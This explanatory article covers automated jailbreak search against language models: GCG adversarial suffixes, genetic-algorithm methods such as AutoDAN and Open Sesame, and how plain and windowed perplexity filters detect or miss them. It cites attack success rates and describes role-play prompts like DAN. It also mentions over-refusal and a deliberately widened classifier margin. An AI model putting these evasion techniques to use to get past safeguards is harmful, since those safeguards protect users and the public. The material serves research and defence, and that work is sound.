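# Genetic algorithms and fuzzing for generating fluent jailbreak prompts, and the limits of perplexity filters

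## Jailbreaks, automated red-teaming and the safeguards around a language model

A jailbreak is an input that gets a language model to give help that its developer trained it to refuse or set filters to block. People wrote the earliest jailbreaks by hand. Since 2023 researchers have also found them by automated search, in which a program proposes a prompt, sends it to a model, scores the reply, and uses the score to choose the next prompt. Two forms of this search are genetic algorithms, which breed new prompts from the better-scoring old ones, and fuzzing, a software-testing method that mutates existing inputs and keeps those that expose a failure. Both can produce prompts that read like ordinary English, which are hard to catch with a perplexity filter, an early defence that blocks text to which a language model assigns a very low probability.

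### Tokens, probabilities and refusals

A language model works on tokens, which are short pieces of text: a common word, part of a rarer word, a punctuation mark. Given the tokens so far, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. Software picks one according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the step. After the words "She filled the kettle with", a model might give "water" a probability of 0.8, "milk" 0.01 and "parliament" less than one in a million (the figures are invented). Multiplying the probabilities of successive tokens gives the probability of a whole passage:

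p(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ) = p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) × … × p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

The upright bar means "given". The same calculation works on text the model did not write, so anyone with access to the probabilities can run a user's prompt through a model and see how likely each token was in its place. A perplexity filter uses this calculation, averaged over the prompt's tokens.

The probabilities come from training. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by over 100 independent experts, developers first expose a model to billions or trillions of examples of text and other material. This pre-training produces a "base model" with broad abilities and no particular tendency to refuse requests, so developers add refusals afterwards. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), a technical report from an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind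 and Anthropic, describes the usual methods. In supervised fine-tuning, developers continue training the model on examples of the behaviour they want, including refusals of dangerous requests. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare the model's answers, and developers reward the model for producing the kind they prefer. Some developers use another AI system to make some of these comparisons, based on a written set of principles.

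Safety training changes the probabilities of a model's next words, so that after a request for working malware, the model is far more likely to begin a refusal than an answer. The model mostly keeps the ability to write the answer, though. The Frontier Model Forum concedes that current safety training modifies surface behaviour without altering the underlying capabilities. A jailbreak therefore only needs to supply a context in which refusal is no longer the likely continuation.

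Developers can try to filter dangerous knowledge out of the training data. But much of that knowledge has legitimate uses, such as vaccine research or defending computer networks, and a model can sometimes reconstruct a missing piece from harmless ones. Refusal training also has gaps. Researchers have seen chatbots behave harmfully more often when the language in use makes up little of their training data, and a request that a model refuses when stated plainly may succeed after rewording. Stronger refusal training leads to over-refusal, in which the model also refuses ordinary medical questions.

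### The layers around a deployed model

Most people who use a language model do so through a larger system. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives GPT-5 as an example of a model and ChatGPT as an example of a system, which combines several models with a chat interface, web access and content processing. Both the model and the system around it have safeguards.

Suppose a user asks a hosted chatbot for malware. An input filter can block the prompt before it reaches the model. If the prompt passes, the model may still refuse. If the model begins to comply, an output filter can block the response, in some systems while the model is still generating it. Both filters are often safety classifiers, which are models that block prompts or responses they score as harmful. The provider can also monitor the account over time for signs of misuse and, depending on what it finds, end the session,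 send the case to a human reviewer or, in severe cases, go to the police. Some providers also verify users' identities before giving them access to the more sensitive capabilities.

Engineers call layered safeguards defence in depth. The *International AI Safety Report: Second Key Update* (2025) compares the layers to slices of Swiss cheese, where a threat gets through only if the holes line up. If each of three layers missed one harmful request in ten, and the misses were independent, one harmful request in a thousand would get past all three. But the misses may not be independent, because an attacker who knows about the layers can look for a prompt that passes all of them. The *Second Key Update* cites research in which attacks built to break each layer in turn defeated several together. Attackers can also split a harmful task into innocent-looking steps and spread them over different accounts,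 which leaves little for a classifier to detect if it checks one message at a time.

Even when nobody is attacking, filters use computing power, can delay replies, and block some people who mean no harm. In a post on the safeguards of its model Claude Fable 5, Anthropic (2026) describes a "safety margin" around its cybersecurity classifiers, a band of harmless and low-risk requests that it deliberately blocks so that fewer dangerous ones get through. The company made this margin wider for Fable 5 than for earlier models and accepted that this would cause more false positives (harmless prompts that a filter wrongly flags).

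None of the outer layers restricts someone who downloads a model and runs it on their own machine. They can leave out the filters and retrain the model until it stops refusing, after which they don't need a jailbreak. Jailbreaks and filters therefore matter mostly for models that a company hosts and others use over the internet.

### Why attackers and developers want the same tools

Red-teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find its failures before others do. Developers employ their own red teams, hire outside ones and pay bounties to people who report weaknesses. They want attacks in bulk because one of the main ways to harden a model is adversarial training, in which they construct attacks and train the model to handle them properly. This requires specific examples of failure, which successful jailbreaks provide. Matt Fredrikson, one of the researchers behind the best-known automated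 attack, said in Carnegie Mellon University's *Researchers Discover New Vulnerability in Large Language Models* that knowing how to mount such attacks is "often the first step in developing a strong defense".

For many purposes, an attacker needs only one jailbreak prompt that works, but developers want to find many different failures. A single prompt reveals only one weakness, and a model trained against it may still fail on similar prompts. Automated prompt generation therefore appeals to developers at least as much as to attackers.

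The *AI Security Leaderboard*, which the non-profit FAR.AI launched in July 2026, is a recent example of automated red-teaming. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* explains that FAR.AI's researchers broke known jailbreaks into building blocks and wrote a toolkit that recombines them into new attacks. They were looking for universal jailbreaks, which they defined as methods that work on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a risk domain, such as biological weapons or cybersecurity, without a redesign for each request. The press release *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports 1,000 randomly assembled and 500 expert-guided attacks on each of four leading models. These produced 448 distinct universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5, 249 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. The randomly assembled attacks accounted for 63 of the successes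 on Grok and 18 of those on Gemini. Because the toolkit drew on publicly documented techniques, the results for Claude and GPT show resistance to recombinations of known methods. They are weaker evidence of resistance to an attacker who invents a new method, and FAR.AI itself describes its test as a floor.

Gleave writes in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that OpenAI and Anthropic are the only frontier developers with any concrete route for reporting jailbreaks. He leads FAR.AI, which tests models for many frontier developers before release, yet even he describes developers who listen but dispute the severity of a finding and promise no action.

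Jailbreaks differ enormously in what they unlock, so a count of successful prompts does not measure their severity. In mid-2026 the United States government restricted exports of Claude Fable 5 after Amazon reportedly got round its safeguards by rewording a security exercise, and the model was unavailable for three weeks. Techzine's *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook* agreed with Anthropic that the jailbreak was minor, because less capable models could find the same security holes. The Frontier Model Forum has since published a draft scale for such disputes. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* explains that the scale covers jailbreaks that unlock help with cyberattacks, and that it gives most weight to how far that help exceeds what an attacker could already get elsewhere.

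An attacker's or red team's options also depend on their access. With white-box access, the attacker has the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and knows how every defence works. With grey-box access, the attacker has only part of this, such as the output token probabilities but not the weights. With black-box access, the attacker can only send prompts and read replies.

Researchers do not all define white-box and gray-box access the same way. In the survey *Jailbreak Attacks and Defenses Against Large Language Models*, Yi, Liu and colleagues (2024) classify attacks that use output probabilities as white-box. In *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023) use "gray-box" for a commercial service that keeps its weights and filters secret, and they consider this the realistic case to defend.

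### From role-play to optimised suffixes

Early jailbreaks were short prompts. A well-known family, DAN (short for "Do Anything Now"), was meant to get ChatGPT to ignore its safety rules. Other prompts asked the model to speak as a fictional character or an expert not bound by the usual restrictions. Kumari, in *Explained*, a newspaper guide to the subject from November 2026, traces such tricks to a tension in training, since developers want a model to follow instructions but also to refuse some of them. Role-play presents a forbidden request as a permitted instruction. These prompts took ingenuity to write and were brittle.

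Automating attacks was harder for text than for images. An attacker can fool an image classifier by calculating which tiny changes to pixel values will help. Text can't be changed by tiny amounts, because a token can only be replaced by a different token. By 2019, researchers had found ways around this for simpler language systems, including trigger strings that caused unwanted behaviour on many inputs. The breakthrough for chatbots came in July 2023, when Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) presented the method now known as greedy coordinate gradient, or GCG, in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. Their later retrospective, *Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, calls it the first automated jailbreaking method for large language models. That description is generous, since they described GCG in the 2023 abstract as improving on "past automatic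 prompt generation methods", but it did set off the research that followed.

GCG is an optimiser that appends a string, called an adversarial suffix, to a request the model would refuse, then repeatedly alters the string to make an affirmative reply more probable. The search needs white-box access, but the finished suffix can be used without it. Zou and colleagues optimised a suffix on two versions of Vicuna, a small open model, and it also worked on the public versions of ChatGPT, Bard and Claude at the time. An attacker could therefore develop a suffix on an open model and use it against a closed one.

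The suffixes transferred unevenly to other models. Jain and colleagues optimised suffixes on two small open models, Vicuna and Guanaco. The attack success rate, here the share of attempts that achieved the jailbreak, was 79 per cent on Vicuna and 96 per cent on Guanaco. On three models not used in the optimisation, it was 70, 12 and 4 per cent. The search also required a lot of computation, with a budget of 513,000 model evaluations.

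GCG's suffixes were also easy to spot because they were gibberish. The search scores a suffix only by the model's reply, so it does not favour grammatical strings over meaningless ones, which are far more numerous. A language model assigns very low probabilities to the tokens in gibberish, and a filter can check for this. Jain and colleagues built such a filter and set its threshold so that plainly worded harmful requests would pass, so any prompt it blocked was blocked because of the suffix. At most 1 per cent of the GCG prompts got through on any of the five models.

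To test the filter more fairly, Jain and colleagues then changed the optimiser's goal so that it looked for strings that were both effective and probable. The optimiser could not achieve both, and as the weight on probability rose, the attack soon did no better than the request alone. The filter also flagged between 6 and 9 per cent of harmless prompts on average, depending on the version, which they thought too many for a filter that simply rejects what it flags. They limited the good result to the optimisers that existed in 2023 and left open whether better ones would come.

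Perplexity filters are also limited because they flag improbable text, and hand-written role-play prompts are made of normal sentences. In 2023 this seemed tolerable, because each of those prompts took a person time and thought to write, while the attacks that machines could produce in quantity looked like noise. But a 2024 survey by Yi and colleagues already listed automated methods that optimise for readability as well as success. The resulting prompts get past perplexity filters, which leaves open how to detect them.

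## What perplexity measures and how a filter uses it

A perplexity filter does not measure harm, so a plainly worded request for malware can score about the same as one for a cake recipe. The filter can catch a jailbreak only if the jailbreak makes the text harder to predict.

### From token probabilities to perplexity

The product of a text's token probabilities is a poor guide to how natural the text is. Every extra token makes it smaller, so a long and well-written letter is less probable than three words of nonsense. Perplexity corrects for length. The textbook chapter *N-gram Language Models* defines it as one divided by the text's probability, with the nth root then taken for a text of n tokens. An equivalent formula uses logarithms:

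perplexity(x) = exp[ −(1/n) × Σ ln p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁) ]

Here ln is the natural logarithm, Σ sums over all n tokens, and exp is the exponential function, which reverses the logarithm. A token's loss is the negative logarithm of its probability, so perplexity is the exponential of the average loss. A token with a probability of 1 has a loss of 0, one with a probability of 0.5 has a loss of about 0.7, and one with a probability of 0.001 has a loss of about 6.9.

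Two invented texts of four tokens each show the scale:

| Text | Token probabilities | Losses | Average loss | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.5, 0.25, 0.1, 0.2 | 0.69, 1.39, 2.30, 1.61 | 1.50 | about 4.5 |
| Strange | 0.01, 0.001, 0.002, 0.005 | 4.61, 6.91, 6.21, 5.30 | 5.76 | about 316 |

A perplexity of 4.5 means that the model predicted the text about as well as if it had been choosing among four or five equally likely tokens at each step. *N-gram Language Models* illustrates this with a language of three words (red, green and blue). A model that gives each word a probability of one third has a perplexity of 3 on any text. A model that gives red a probability of 0.8 and the other two 0.1 each has a perplexity of 1.89 on the text "red red red red blue", because it predicts most of the words well. The lowest possible perplexity is 1, which occurs when the model gives every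 token in the text a probability of 1. The lecture notes *Probabilistic Language Models 1.0* describe the opposite case, a model that spreads its probability evenly over a vocabulary of V words and so has a perplexity of V.

Perplexity depends on the scoring model as well as the text. The textbook's example uses three simple models trained on the same 38 million words from the *Wall Street Journal*. On the same test articles, a model that ignored context had a perplexity of 962, one that used the previous word had 170, and one that used the previous two words had 109. Perplexities from different models are comparable only if the models share a vocabulary. An operator who changes the scoring model therefore has to set the filter's threshold again.

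The filter can compute perplexity with any model whose token probabilities are available, not just the model it protects, so an operator can use a small open model to screen prompts for a large closed one.

### An early test on machine-made and hand-written jailbreaks

In *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*, Alon and Kamfonas (2023) tested the simplest kind of filter, which computes one perplexity for the whole prompt. They used GCG, the optimiser that produces gibberish suffixes, to make 1,407 prompts from 67 harmful goals, which took 50 hours on one high-end graphics processor. They added 79 human-written jailbreaks for GPT-4 and about 175,000 harmless prompts, including reading-comprehension questions, programming tasks and messages from real conversations. They then computed each prompt's perplexity with GPT-2, a small open model that OpenAI released in 2019.

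As expected, the GCG prompts had high perplexity. Nearly 90 per cent were above 1,000, and every one that counted as a real attack was above 200. The prompts below 200 still contained the optimiser's starting placeholder, a punctuation mark repeated many times, and had a perplexity below 18. Alon and Kamfonas excluded them because the placeholder does not jailbreak anything. These prompts show that text can have low perplexity without being fluent, because repetition is easy to predict even when it does not read like natural prose.

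The harmless prompts caused more difficulty. Some had a perplexity ten times higher than the attacks. High scores occurred mostly among single words and short phrases from conversations, particularly those containing:

- words from languages other than English
- mathematical expressions
- programming code
- misspellings or unusual symbols

GPT-2 learned mostly from English web pages, so it predicts these kinds of text less well. Short prompts also tend to have high perplexity, because their first few tokens have little context before them and there are few others to bring the average down. A three-token prompt with losses of 9, 6 and 6 has a perplexity of about 1,100. If another 30 tokens follow with a loss of 3 each, the perplexity falls to about 29. Some one-word messages, such as "yes" and "continue", had no defined perplexity, presumably because the software scores each token from the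 ones before it and a single token has none.

Alon and Kamfonas dealt with this by training a classifier on both perplexity and prompt length, using an algorithm that combines many small decision trees. A GCG prompt is always fairly long because it consists of a complete request followed by a suffix, whereas many of the harmless prompts with very high perplexity were very short. The classifier could learn, for example, that high perplexity is suspicious in a prompt of 60 tokens but not in a prompt of four.

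They compared this classifier with plain thresholds by means of the F₂ score. This combines recall (R), the share of attacks that the filter flags, with precision (P), the share of flagged prompts that are attacks:

F₂ = 5PR / (4P + R)

The formula gives recall more weight, on the view that missing an attack is worse than blocking a harmless prompt. The best simple perplexity threshold was about 1,000.

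| Attacks in the test set | Threshold of 400 | Threshold of 1,000 | Perplexity and length |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG and hand-written | 83.3% | 87.2% | 94.2% |
| GCG only | 87.0% | 91.6% | 99.1% |

The classifier caught 355 of the 359 real GCG attacks in the test set but missed all 23 hand-written jailbreaks. Twenty-three is a small sample, but the reason for the failure does not depend on sample size. The hand-written prompts had perplexities and lengths in the same range as ordinary prompts, so the classifier could not have used these measures to separate them, even with a better threshold.

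### Why some filters divide the prompt into windows

Averaging the loss over a whole prompt can hide a strange passage inside a long ordinary one. For example, a text of 500 tokens with an average loss of 3 has a perplexity of about 20. Adding 20 strange tokens with a loss of 9 each raises the average loss to (500 × 3 + 20 × 9) / 520, or about 3.23. The perplexity rises only to about 25, which is lower than that of many harmless prompts.

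Windowed perplexity avoids the problem by scoring short stretches of the text separately. The filter cuts the prompt into consecutive windows of, say, ten tokens, and flags the prompt if any window's perplexity exceeds the threshold. In the example, a window wholly inside the strange passage has an average loss of 9 and a perplexity of about 8,100, because the average no longer includes the 500 ordinary tokens.

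Windows matter less when the request is short. If the ordinary part has only 20 tokens, the average loss with the suffix is 6 and the whole prompt has a perplexity of about 400, which is high enough to stand out. This probably explains why the plain filter that Jain and colleagues tested on requests of about a sentence each stopped nearly all GCG prompts. Their windowed filter stopped the rest.

A long window dilutes a short strange passage, just as a whole prompt does, while a short window is noisy because one rare surname or web address can dominate it. Even a strange passage as long as the window may be split between two windows. If half of a ten-token window is strange and half is ordinary, its perplexity is about 400 instead of 8,100. Jain and colleagues tried several window sizes against suffixes of different lengths and found that ten tokens worked best on average.

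A windowed filter also has more chances to flag a harmless prompt. If each window of ordinary text independently had a 1 in 1,000 chance of exceeding the threshold, a harmless 500-token prompt split into 50 windows would have a nearly 5 per cent chance of being flagged. An operator can raise the threshold to compensate, but the filter will then miss milder anomalies.

Jain and colleagues tested both filters on AlpacaEval, a set of ordinary instructions for chatbots. On average, 93.7 per cent of these prompts passed the plain filter and 91.1 per cent passed the windowed one, but the results differed widely between the five models. Switching from the plain filter to the windowed one lowered the pass rate from 94.3 to 83.9 per cent with Guanaco, but raised it slightly with ChatGLM, from 95.7 to 97.5 per cent. The windowed filter was not always stricter because the two filters had separate thresholds.

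### Where the threshold comes from

Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but also flags more harmless prompts. No threshold is the natural choice, and researchers have used quite different rules to set it.

Jain and colleagues set the filter's threshold at the highest perplexity of any prompt in AdvBench, a collection of plainly worded harmful requests. For the windowed filter, they used the highest perplexity of any window in those prompts. This rule isolates the effect of the suffix, but it makes the threshold depend on the single oddest prompt in the collection.

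Such a rule was less effective in a later test. *SoK* (2025), a review of tools for blocking jailbreaks, also set the threshold at the highest perplexity among plain harmful requests, but used a different collection, JailbreakBench, and a different scorer, Llama-2-7B. The filter let through 62 per cent of the GCG prompts and reduced successful GCG attacks on Llama-3-8B only from 13 in 100 to 10 in 100. It also had the lowest false positive rate of the 13 configurations compared on OR-Bench, a set of harmless prompts that look harmful. A high threshold would produce both the weak protection and the low false positive rate, because few prompts of any kind would exceed it. But the attacks also differed from those of Jain and colleagues, so the comparison can't show how much of the difference in results is due to the threshold.

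*SelfGrader* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) also reports that 62 per cent of GCG prompts passed the filter, and attributes the filter's poor results to thresholds calibrated on outside data. Its figures for the filter match those in *SoK* for every attack included in both comparisons. The two papers probably used the same prompts, in which case the match is not independent confirmation.

Other rules set the threshold using prompts an operator wants to let through. *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks* (2025) uses the lowest value that flags none of the unaltered prompts. This guarantees no false positives on that sample, but the filter may still flag acceptable prompts outside it.

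A filter's threshold can also be set from attack prompts. NVIDIA's *Jailbreak Protection*, a documentation page for its NeMo Guardrails software, describes a filter that was still available in October 2026. The filter uses a larger version of GPT-2 to separately score the beginning and end of a prompt, where an optimiser usually attaches its string. It checks only prompts of more than 20 words, which avoids the problem of very short ones. NVIDIA generated 50 GCG prompts and set the default threshold, about 1,850, at the second-lowest perplexity among them.

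NVIDIA reports that this threshold catches 49 of the 50 GCG prompts. The way the company chose the threshold almost guaranteed that result, so testing how well the filter generalises would require new GCG prompts. The false positive rate is more informative: 0.04 per cent on a collection of harmless prompts, far below what Jain and colleagues found. But NVIDIA intends the filter only for English and warns of significantly more false positives on code and other languages.

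Perplexity filters take little compute. NVIDIA measured an average delay of just over a tenth of a second on a GPU, but two to three seconds on a CPU.

### Why most flagged prompts can be harmless

A false positive rate of 1 per cent sounds low, but its practical meaning depends on the base rate, the share of all prompts that are jailbreaks. Call this share b, the filter's detection rate d and its false positive rate f. The share of flagged prompts that are really jailbreaks is then:

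bd / [bd + (1 − b)f]

Suppose 1 prompt in 10,000 is a jailbreak, and a filter detects 90 per cent of jailbreaks with a false positive rate of 1 per cent. Out of 10,000 prompts, it will flag on average 0.9 jailbreaks and about 100 harmless prompts, so jailbreaks make up less than 1 per cent of the flagged prompts. Perfect detection would barely change this share, because it would add only 0.1 flagged jailbreaks on average. Cutting the false positive rate to 0.1 per cent would raise the share to about 8 per cent.

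By the same calculation, the average false positive rate that Jain and colleagues found for the plain filter would produce about 630 false alarms among the 10,000 prompts. Their rate for the windowed filter would produce nearly 890. NVIDIA's rate of 0.04 per cent would produce only four, so about one flagged prompt in five would be a jailbreak, provided the jailbreak was a GCG type and the harmless prompts resembled NVIDIA's sample.

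The F₂ scores from Alon and Kamfonas also depend on the base rate of attacks. Just under 1 per cent of their prompts were attacks, more than 80 times the share in this example. The same classifier would have lower precision, and therefore a lower F₂ score, on traffic with fewer attacks.

How much false alarms matter depends on what happens to the flagged prompts. Jain and colleagues called perplexity filtering alone "heavy-handed", but they saw promise in using it to select prompts for another defence or to help identify malicious users. Suppose a second check, with the same 90 per cent detection rate and 1 per cent false positive rate, examines only the prompts that the first one flagged. If the two checks' errors were independent, about 0.8 jailbreaks and one harmless prompt would remain. Nearly half of the prompts flagged twice would be jailbreaks, but the second check would miss some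 that the first had caught.

NVIDIA's software includes another rule, meant to catch jailbreaks that a perplexity threshold misses. It divides a prompt's length by its perplexity and flags high results, which come from long, predictable text. Many role-play jailbreaks fit this description, but so do many detailed instructions and pasted documents. On NVIDIA's own data, the rule caught 31 per cent of jailbreaks and wrongly flagged 7.4 per cent of harmless prompts. At those rates, 10,000 prompts containing one jailbreak would produce about 740 false alarms, and the rule would probably miss the jailbreak. When NVIDIA inspected the false positives, it found that some were mislabelled and a substantial number resembled system prompts, the standing instructions that developers write for a model.

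### When the optimiser also aims for low perplexity

All of these detection rates for GCG come from an optimiser that made no attempt to avoid the filter. An adaptive attack is one designed or tuned against the particular defence it faces. In the adaptive test that Jain and colleagues ran, the optimiser had to reduce a weighted sum of two losses:

total loss = (1 − α) × target loss + α × perplexity loss

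The target loss is low when the model is likely to begin the affirmative reply the attacker wants. The perplexity loss is low when the suffix is easy to predict. Setting α to 0 gives ordinary GCG, and setting it to 1 optimises only for predictable text. Jain and colleagues tried several values in between on 100 harmful requests.

Almost all the prompts passed the plain filter with even a modest weight on perplexity. The windowed filter blocked many more, and only about 20 per cent of the prompts passed it at the highest weight at which the attack still worked.

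The attack did better when Jain and colleagues shortened the suffix to an intermediate length. Its success rate was 52 per cent, compared with 32 per cent at the original length and 34 per cent at a still shorter one. About 32 per cent of the intermediate-length prompts passed the windowed filter, compared with 17 per cent at the original length. The success and pass rates are separate, so they do not give the share of prompts that both passed the filter and worked. They do show that predictability and effectiveness conflicted less than the first version of the test suggested.

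Jain and colleagues attribute the conflict to the difficulty of searching through text. With a fixed compute budget, GCG tests only a tiny fraction of the possible strings, so its failure to find prompts that are both predictable and effective does not establish that such prompts are rare. The hand-written jailbreaks that Alon and Kamfonas collected were already evidence that people could find them.

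Alon and Kamfonas also knew that researchers attacking software that analyses sentence structure had, in 2020, included GPT-2's perplexity in their objective to keep machine-generated adversarial sentences fluent. They acknowledged that their own filter would not help against any attack with the perplexity of human text. Later tests support this, including one in *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026) in which a perplexity detector flagged none of 3,000 records at any of five thresholds. A search can keep its prompts fluent by starting from readable sentences and making only readable changes, whereas GCG starts from a meaningless string and has to reach fluent text.

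## Genetic algorithms that evolve prompts

A genetic algorithm keeps a group of candidate solutions, scores them, and builds the next group mostly from the better ones. John Holland set out the method in a 1975 book, and engineers use it where they can measure how good a solution is but cannot calculate how to improve it. The method suits prompts because researchers can easily count how often a prompt gets the desired result, but the count does not show them which word to change.

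### The parts of the algorithm

The candidates form a population, and each round of replacement produces a new generation. Fitness is the score by which the algorithm ranks the candidates. Four operations turn one generation into the next:

- Selection picks parents at random, with better odds for fitter candidates.
- Elitism copies the best few candidates unchanged, so a good one cannot disappear by bad luck.
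- Crossover combines parts of two parents.
- Mutation makes a random change to a candidate.

GCG needs a gradient, but none of these operations does. A gradient shows how much a score would rise or fall if each number in a calculation changed slightly. A model turns every token into a list of numbers, and GCG calculates a gradient for those numbers, which requires the model's weights. A slightly altered list usually matches no token, so GCG uses the gradient only as a rough guide to which replacement tokens to try.

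A genetic algorithm changes the text, scores the result and compares the scores. It works the same way whether the score comes from the model's probabilities, a word counter or a person's rating. If the score depends only on the model's replies, black-box access is enough. But every comparison requires running the model and yields only one number, so the search may need many runs.

### One generation worked by hand

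Suppose the goal is a prompt that makes a chatbot answer any question in exactly six words. The fitness of a prompt is the share of ten test questions that the chatbot answers at that length. Here are four candidates with invented scores:

| Candidate | Text | Fitness | Chance of selection per draw |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Keep it short. Answer the question. | 0.2 | 19.2% |
| B | Use six words. Be helpful. | 0.4 | 23.4% |
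| C | Write one short sentence. Count the words before you reply. | 0.5 | 25.9% |
| D | Reply in exactly six words. Do not explain your answer. | 0.7 | 31.6% |

The last column comes from the softmax function, which turns a list of scores s into probabilities:

P(i) = exp(sᵢ) / Σ exp(sⱼ)

For D, exp(0.7) is 2.014 and the four exponentials add up to 6.376, so its chance is 2.014 / 6.376, or 0.316. *EvoPrompt* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2023), which evolves prompts for ordinary language tasks, instead uses roulette-wheel selection, which makes the chance directly proportional to fitness. That would give A 11 per cent and D 39 per cent.

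The algorithm first copies D into the next generation, because D is the best candidate. Three places remain, and suppose the draws for them produce C, D and B. (A had a slightly better than even chance of missing all three draws.) The algorithm leaves B alone and crosses C with D by exchanging their second sentences, which gives two children:

- E: "Write one short sentence. Do not explain your answer."
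- F: "Reply in exactly six words. Count the words before you reply."

Mutation then rewords F as "Use exactly six words. Count them before you reply." Suppose that in testing, E scores 0.3 and F scores 0.8. The new population of D, B, E and F raises the average fitness from 0.45 to 0.55 and the best score from 0.7 to 0.8. E did worse than both its parents because it inherited the less useful half of each. The algorithm has no information about why E failed, but the low score makes E less likely to become a parent.

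The search depends on a fitness score that measures partial success. If the score had recorded only whether a prompt worked on all ten questions, prompts A, B, C and D would all have scored 0, and selection among them would have been random.

### Where the fluency comes from

The children in this example are readable because the crossover exchanged whole sentences and the mutation was a sensible rewording. Cutting C and D after their third words instead could have produced "Reply in exactly sentence. Count the words before you reply.", and replacing a random token could have produced "Reply in exactly kettle words." A genetic algorithm allows both changes, and if fitness depends only on the reply, selection does not penalize prompts for being unreadable.

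*Open Sesame! Universal Black-Box Jailbreaking of Large Language Models* (Lapid, Langberg and Sipper, 2023) used this kind of token-level search to evolve jailbreak suffixes, starting from random strings of tokens. Crossover cut two suffixes at a random point and swapped the pieces, and mutation replaced tokens with random ones. The fitness score measured how close the model's reply was in meaning to an agreeable target sentence, using a separate model that converted both texts into lists of numbers representing their meaning. The search therefore needed only the model's replies, but it used 50,000 to 150,000 queries.

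By the study's own measure, adding the suffixes to requests that the search had not used raised the average success rate from 0.6 to about 95 per cent on Vicuna and from 16 to about 98 per cent on Llama 2. But the suffixes were gibberish. Lapid and colleagues call the tokens "garbage" and accept that a perplexity check might detect them.

The random start explains much of this. Tokens drawn uniformly from a vocabulary of size V have an average loss of at least ln V under any scoring model with the same vocabulary. For a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, the minimum is a loss of about 10.4, or a perplexity of 32,000. Selection could lead the population towards more predictable strings only if those strings also happened to get better replies.

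Liu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *AutoDAN*, also used a genetic algorithm, but their prompts were readable. They started from a human-written jailbreak of the DAN family and had a language model reword it in different ways to make the first population. (Zhu and colleagues gave the name AutoDAN to a separate method, which Yi and colleagues describe as gradient-based.) Fitness was the logarithm of the probability that the model would begin its reply with a set agreeable opening:

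fitness(prompt) = ln p(opening | prompt, request)

This formula has no term for perplexity, so an unreadable candidate would have been just as likely to be selected as a parent as a readable one with the same score. AutoDAN's fluency therefore came from starting with fluent text and changing it with operations that mostly kept it fluent.

AutoDAN searches at two levels. At the sentence level, it exchanges whole sentences between prompts and has a language model reword some of the results. At the word level, it estimates which words tend to appear in the better-scoring prompts and puts them in place of words with similar meanings elsewhere. Liu and colleagues tested a version with only the sentence level and a version with both, and measured average perplexity with GPT-2:

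| Prompts | Vicuna | Guanaco | Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written starting prompt | 23 | 23 | 23 |
| AutoDAN, sentence level only | 37 | 39 | 40 |
| AutoDAN, both levels | 46 | 39 | 54 |
| GCG | 1,532 | 459 | 1,028 |

The search made the text less predictable than the original, but still far more predictable than GCG's suffixes. Adding the word-level search raised perplexity clearly on two models and barely on the third. This would make sense if the prompts inherit their fluency from the original text, because a substitute word may have the right meaning but fit awkwardly in its new sentence.

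Guo and colleagues make the same point about harmless prompts. They argue that the usual evolutionary operations change each element of a sequence independently, and so ignore the connections between tokens that make a text coherent. *EvoPrompt* therefore has a language model do both crossover and mutation. Meyerson (2023), in *Language Model Crossover*, had already shown that a language model can produce offspring when given several parent texts as examples, and had used this to evolve sentences, equations and Python code. More recent systems for improving ordinary prompts take a similar approach. *MOPrompt* (2025) contrasts this approach with operators that "manipulate text superficially", and *ReflectivePrompt* (2025) lists readability as one of its benefits.

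Mutating prompts with a language model keeps them fluent and their perplexity low, even though the search never measures perplexity. The model generates tokens to which it assigns fairly high probability, and a scoring model trained on similar text will usually assign them high probability too.

The two jailbreak studies differ in both the starting text and how it is rewritten, so comparing them can't show how much each contributes to fluency. Separating the two effects would take one search that starts from human-written text and mutates random tokens, and another that starts from random tokens and has a language model rewrite them. Random mutations would probably make a readable prompt unreadable within a few generations, since few random replacements fit their context.

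### AutoDAN and GCG under a perplexity filter

Liu and colleagues then put a perplexity filter in front of the three models, with a threshold based on the plain requests in AdvBench. They counted an attack as successful if the reply contained none of a list of refusal phrases. With the filter in place, GCG's success rate fell from 97 to 39 per cent on Vicuna, from 98 to 41 per cent on Guanaco, and from 45 per cent to zero on Llama 2. The two-level version of AutoDAN succeeded 98, 98 and 61 per cent of the time on these models, respectively, with or without the filter.

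This filter was weaker than Jain and colleagues' filter, which let through at most 1 per cent of GCG prompts. A stricter threshold would have blocked more GCG prompts but might not have stopped AutoDAN. GCG's average perplexity was at least eight times AutoDAN's on every model, so a threshold could be set well below GCG's average and well above AutoDAN's. But the averages do not show how many individual AutoDAN prompts had unusually high perplexity.

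The search also made the starting prompt much more effective. On Llama 2, the human-written prompt succeeded on 2 per cent of requests and the evolved prompts on 61 per cent. On Vicuna, the human-written prompt already succeeded on 34 per cent, so evolution accounted for less of AutoDAN's success there.

AutoDAN's prompts evolved on Llama 2 succeeded on 73 per cent of requests when transferred to Vicuna, while GCG's succeeded on 14 per cent. Liu and colleagues suggest that GCG fits its suffixes too closely to one model's gradients, whereas meaningful text exploits weaknesses that models share. But the human-written prompt that AutoDAN starts from accounts for part of the advantage on Vicuna. The result on GPT-3.5 is better evidence, because that prompt almost never worked there by itself. AutoDAN's prompts from Llama 2 succeeded on 66 per cent of requests to GPT-3.5, and GCG's on 17 per cent.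 AutoDAN's prompts evolved on Vicuna worked on only 6 per cent of requests to Llama 2.

These results are all from 2023, mostly on small open models, and Llama 2 ran without a system prompt. They show that a genetic algorithm could produce fluent jailbreaks that a perplexity filter missed, but not how often AutoDAN would succeed against a model from 2026.

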